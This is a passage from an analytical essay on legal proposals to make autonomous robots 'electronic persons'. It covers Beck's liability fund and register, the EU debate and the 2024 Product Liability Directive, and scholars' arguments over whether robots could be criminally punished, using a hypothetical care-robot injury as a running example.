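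The new status would not protect people who were at fault. Kızılırmak cites pages 141 and 142 of Beck's 2016 article for the view that someone whose negligence contributed to a malfunction would remain criminally liable. In the lecture, Beck adds that if a maker or user caused the malfunction intentionally or through gross negligence, the machine would pay the victim first, and the maker or user would then have to reimburse it.

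### The fund and the register

Beck had worked out more details in a 2013 paper, *Über Sinn und Unsinn von Statusfragen* ("On the Sense and Nonsense of Questions of Status"). As Kızılırmak reports, programmers, manufacturers, sellers and users would all pay into a liability fund, and the machine's own work could add to it. Their contributions would depend on how risky and autonomous the machine was and what people used it for. The fund would cover damage that the machine had clearly caused when nobody could prove that a human was at fault. Each electronic person would also have a number in a public register, like the commercial register for companies, so that people dealing with the machine could look up its risks.

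Suppose a nursing home uses a care robot backed by a fund of €200,000. The manufacturer has paid in €120,000, the software firm €40,000, the home €30,000 and the seller €10,000. The robot drops a resident while lifting her out of bed, and she breaks her hip. Investigators cannot find out why it let go. The resident looks up the robot's number and sues the electronic person. The court awards her €25,000 from the fund, which leaves €175,000 for later claims.

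Suppose it then emerges that the home's manager had ordered the grip sensor switched off to save time. That would probably be gross negligence, so the fund could recover the €25,000, and a prosecutor could charge the manager with negligent bodily injury.

If the manager had merely overlooked a maintenance reminder, the result would be less clear. Under the 2013 version, the fund would not cover the damage, because a human was provably at fault. Under the 2016 version, the fund would pay, and Beck mentions no claim against people who were only slightly careless. The manager might then owe nothing but still be convicted of a crime, since ordinary negligence is enough for a conviction. Much would depend on whether the negligence was ordinary or gross, and Beck says in the same lecture that researchers and makers have no guidelines for drawing that line once a robot has left their control and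 continued to develop.

The fund could also run out. If the resident needed lifelong care costing €600,000, she would get a third of that. Beck acknowledges in a footnote to her chapter in Hilgendorf and Feldle that a new legal entity would not solve every problem by itself, but adds that it would not rule out other solutions. Legislators could therefore combine it with compulsory insurance or let the victim claim the rest from the manufacturer.

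### How far Beck supports the idea

Beck explains the electronic person in some detail but does not recommend it. In the 2018 chapter she lists it as one of four ways to deal with harm that is difficult to trace, and she does not choose between them. The law could hold one party, such as the user, generally liable, as a Munich court did in 2007 in a case about parking sensors. It could hold people liable only for provable mistakes. It could merge everyone behind the robot into a new legal entity, the electronic person. Or it could let society pay, at least for socially useful robots.

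Beck sees little legal difficulty in creating an electronic person, since the law has created artificial persons before. Her doubts are about how it would affect people's ideas of identity, autonomy and personhood. She writes that whoever we hold responsible must be able to "respond". A human response may help a victim come to terms with what happened, and society also needs someone to answer for the kinds of wrongs it normally attributes to people. Responding in this sense requires some kind of freedom, at least from external force. It is hard to see how the nursing home's robot could do this, even if it could pay damages for the broken hip.

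Beck does not oppose such changes to the law, but she wants legislators to make them deliberately and with an awareness of the consequences. When she spoke to Horizons, she again described the electronic person as an idea that she and other researchers had been discussing as a way to secure compensation for victims. She seems to consider it workable for that purpose and to want a public debate before anyone adopts it.

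### Compensation

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution based on Delvaux's draft. Parliament asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, making at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots electronic persons, responsible for making good any damage they cause. The resolution also listed compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots as separate options.

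That separation weakens the case for the electronic person. The resident with the broken hip needs the money in the fund and the number she can use to find it. She would be just as well off if a statute let her claim directly from a fund that no robot owned. Personhood would make it easier for a machine to keep its own earnings and for a court to name a single defendant, but these advantages are modest for such a large change.

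In 2018, experts in robotics, law and other fields objected to the resolution in an open letter to the Commission. According to Kızılırmak, 285 people had signed it by August 2025. The signatories argued that the proposal was based on an overestimate of what robots could do and a misunderstanding of their unpredictability and capacity to learn, and that it was influenced too much by science fiction and sensational press reports. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI did not support the proposal either.

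The complaint about overestimated abilities is weaker now that the systems have improved. Kızılırmak remains sceptical about human-like machines, but he writes that progress between 2020 and 2025 made him reconsider his position. The complaint was also only partly relevant, because an electronic person, like a company, could be sued without having any intelligence of its own. Kızılırmak notes that the Parliament wanted a target for civil claims and did not mean to give robots personal rights.

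Kızılırmak raises the more serious difficulty of deciding what would count as one person. Software can be copied, split up and merged. If the same program controls 5,000 care robots that learn from one another over a network, there might be 5,000 electronic persons or only one. The answer determines whether the resident can claim from €200,000 or from a billion. Legislators could decide that each registered robot is a person, but the register might then have little to do with how the machines work. If a mistake spread from another robot to the one that injured the resident, the fund of the robot that injured her would have to pay.

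A fund might also make manufacturers less careful. Kızılırmak cites the criminal lawyer Schuster for this objection, which applies whenever a common pool pays for one member's mistakes. Beck's scheme partly addresses it because contributions would rise with the machine's risk, much as a driver's insurance premium rises after an accident. Somebody would have to reassess that risk as the machine learned. The duty to reimburse the fund and the threat of prosecution would also give manufacturers a reason to take care, but would do little to deter small savings on safety that nobody could prove.

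As Weigend points out, the European Commission left the electronic person out of its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault-based claims, for instance by letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. It withdrew that proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. Two American states, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, passed statutes that rule out legal personhood for AI.

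The 2024 Product Liability Directive does much of what supporters hoped the electronic person would do. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if nobody was careless. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the injury, a court can presume what the victim shows to be likely.

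If the robot was new enough for the directive to apply, the resident in the example would have a good claim against the manufacturer, because people are entitled to expect that a care robot will not drop them. She would not need a fund or an electronic person. But she would have no claim under the directive if the robot injured her despite being as safe as anyone could expect. She would usually have none either if the manufacturer proved that no one could have discovered the defect with the science and technology of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. Beck's fund would still pay in both cases, but Kızılırmak reports that Hilgendorf and others would rather extend strict liability than create a new kind of person.

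### Punishing the machine

Making a machine an electronic person does not make it guilty of anything. In a 2014 article, *Roboter und Recht*, Müller described the electronic person as a "legal trick" to create a target for claims. Kızılırmak, who takes the point from two Swiss criminal lawyers, accepts that the trick may be useful in civil law. He argues that it achieves nothing in criminal law, because a criminal court has to establish fault and the machine's assets are no evidence of fault.

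Beck was less certain in her 2016 lecture. She asks whether the state could punish an electronic person and admits that this sounds like science fiction. She takes the idea seriously because of a debate about brain research. Some scientists had argued that the brain determines what people decide, and lawyers had replied that this would not make criminal law unnecessary. If people can be responsible for decisions with causes outside their control, Beck asks, why should it matter that a robot's information and values come from outside? It might be enough that the robot can decide.

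In Beck's view, even if researchers showed that a machine's thought processes were the same as a person's, society would still have to decide whether to treat the machine as responsible. She also points out that many countries punish companies. She thinks that if Germany did so too, hardly any obstacle to punishing electronic persons would remain.

The two Swiss lawyers, Simmler and Markwalder (2018), take this line of thought further in *Guilty Robots?*, arguing that blameworthiness is socially constructed. We say that a person acted of her own free will partly because we cannot trace everything that led her to act, and we may one day be unable to trace everything that leads a robot to act. On this view, guilt is not arbitrary, because it serves to uphold a norm that someone has broken. A robot could be guilty once people expected it to obey norms as they expect each other to. Markwalder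 suggested to Horizons that a court might then restrict the robot's computing power or scrap it, mainly to show everyone else that the norm still holds.

Weigend concedes that nobody can disprove such a prediction. But he thinks punishing robots is neither coherent nor practicable at present, and he rejects the comparison with companies. A company makes decisions through its directors, who can understand a conviction, compensate victims and change how the company works. Retribution requires an offender who can in some way feel punished and connect the punishment with what it did. Today's robots cannot do this, though Weigend allows that their "grandchildren" might.

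Weigend has the stronger argument about companies. If a court fined the nursing home's robot €10,000, the money would come from a fund that the manufacturer, the software firm, the seller and the home had paid into. They would bear the cost even if they had done nothing wrong, and the robot would not be aware of the fine. Scrapping the robot might protect other residents, but nobody regards scrapping a faulty lift as punishment. Giannini quotes the lawyer Gerhard Seher, who similarly argues that people can reprogram such systems or shut them down but cannot punish them.

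This objection does not defeat Simmler and Markwalder's theory, which depends on how people will come to see robots. There is a little evidence on that. Weigend cites a 2021 study by Lima, Cha and colleagues, who found that a fairly large share of the public supports punishing robots, although many of the same people know that it would not achieve the usual aims of punishment. This suggests that the wish to blame someone, which worries Danaher, can extend to machines. It does not show that people already expect robots to respect norms, since someone may kick a vending machine that has kept her money without believing that it has wronged her.

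Beck seems to have become more sceptical. Kızılırmak cites her 2020 article for the view that punishing robots is unimaginable in the foreseeable future. He also warns that people might use a guilty machine as a scapegoat, for instance by letting a chatbot do a risky job and blaming it when something goes wrong. Convicting the machine would not by itself acquit anyone, but prosecutors with little time might be tempted to stop investigating once they had a culprit.

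### Sceptic or supporter?

Later scholars have placed Beck on both sides of this debate. Giannini divides writers on AI and criminal law into expansionists, moderates and sceptics, and counts Beck among the sceptics, who defend the traditional principles of criminal law. She praises Beck for wanting to restrict the use of criminal law against new technology and calls Beck's approach "both original and cogent". But Giannini's summary covers only negligence and permissible risk, and leaves out the electronic person, although the term is in the title of Beck's article.

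Kızılırmak, whose book appeared in the series that Beck edits with Hilgendorf, sets out the arguments for personhood and cites the same article, along with several other works, for the claim that a legal system that already recognises companies could recognise machines without much difficulty. He does not share the conclusion. He thinks that all the arguments for robot personhood except the practical ones are contradictory or misconceived, and that even the practical ones face serious difficulties.

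Both classifications are possible because Giannini and Kızılırmak ask different questions. Giannini is mainly interested in whether an AI system can commit a crime, so Beck, who wants less criminal law, looks like a sceptic. Kızılırmak collects arguments about legal status in general, including civil liability, and Beck provides some of them. Neither label fits her very well. Someone who had read only Giannini's summary would be surprised that Beck helped to put forward the electronic person in 2012, though she might seem like a campaigner from Kızılırmak's footnotes alone.

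Giannini also finds it odd that Beck ignores Gabriel Hallevy and Ugo Pagallo, two of the best-known writers on robots and crime outside Germany. She sees this as an example of how German-speaking criminal lawyers cite mostly each other. This criticism is not entirely fair to Beck, whose lecture in Japan refers to several English-language works on the rights and legal status of machines, including a 1992 American article by Lawrence Solum. But the omission of Hallevy matters because he argues that AI systems could meet the requirements of both intentional and negligent crimes. This is the strongest claim anyone has made on the question Beck left open in 2016, and if she had discussed it, she would have had to say whether he was wrong.
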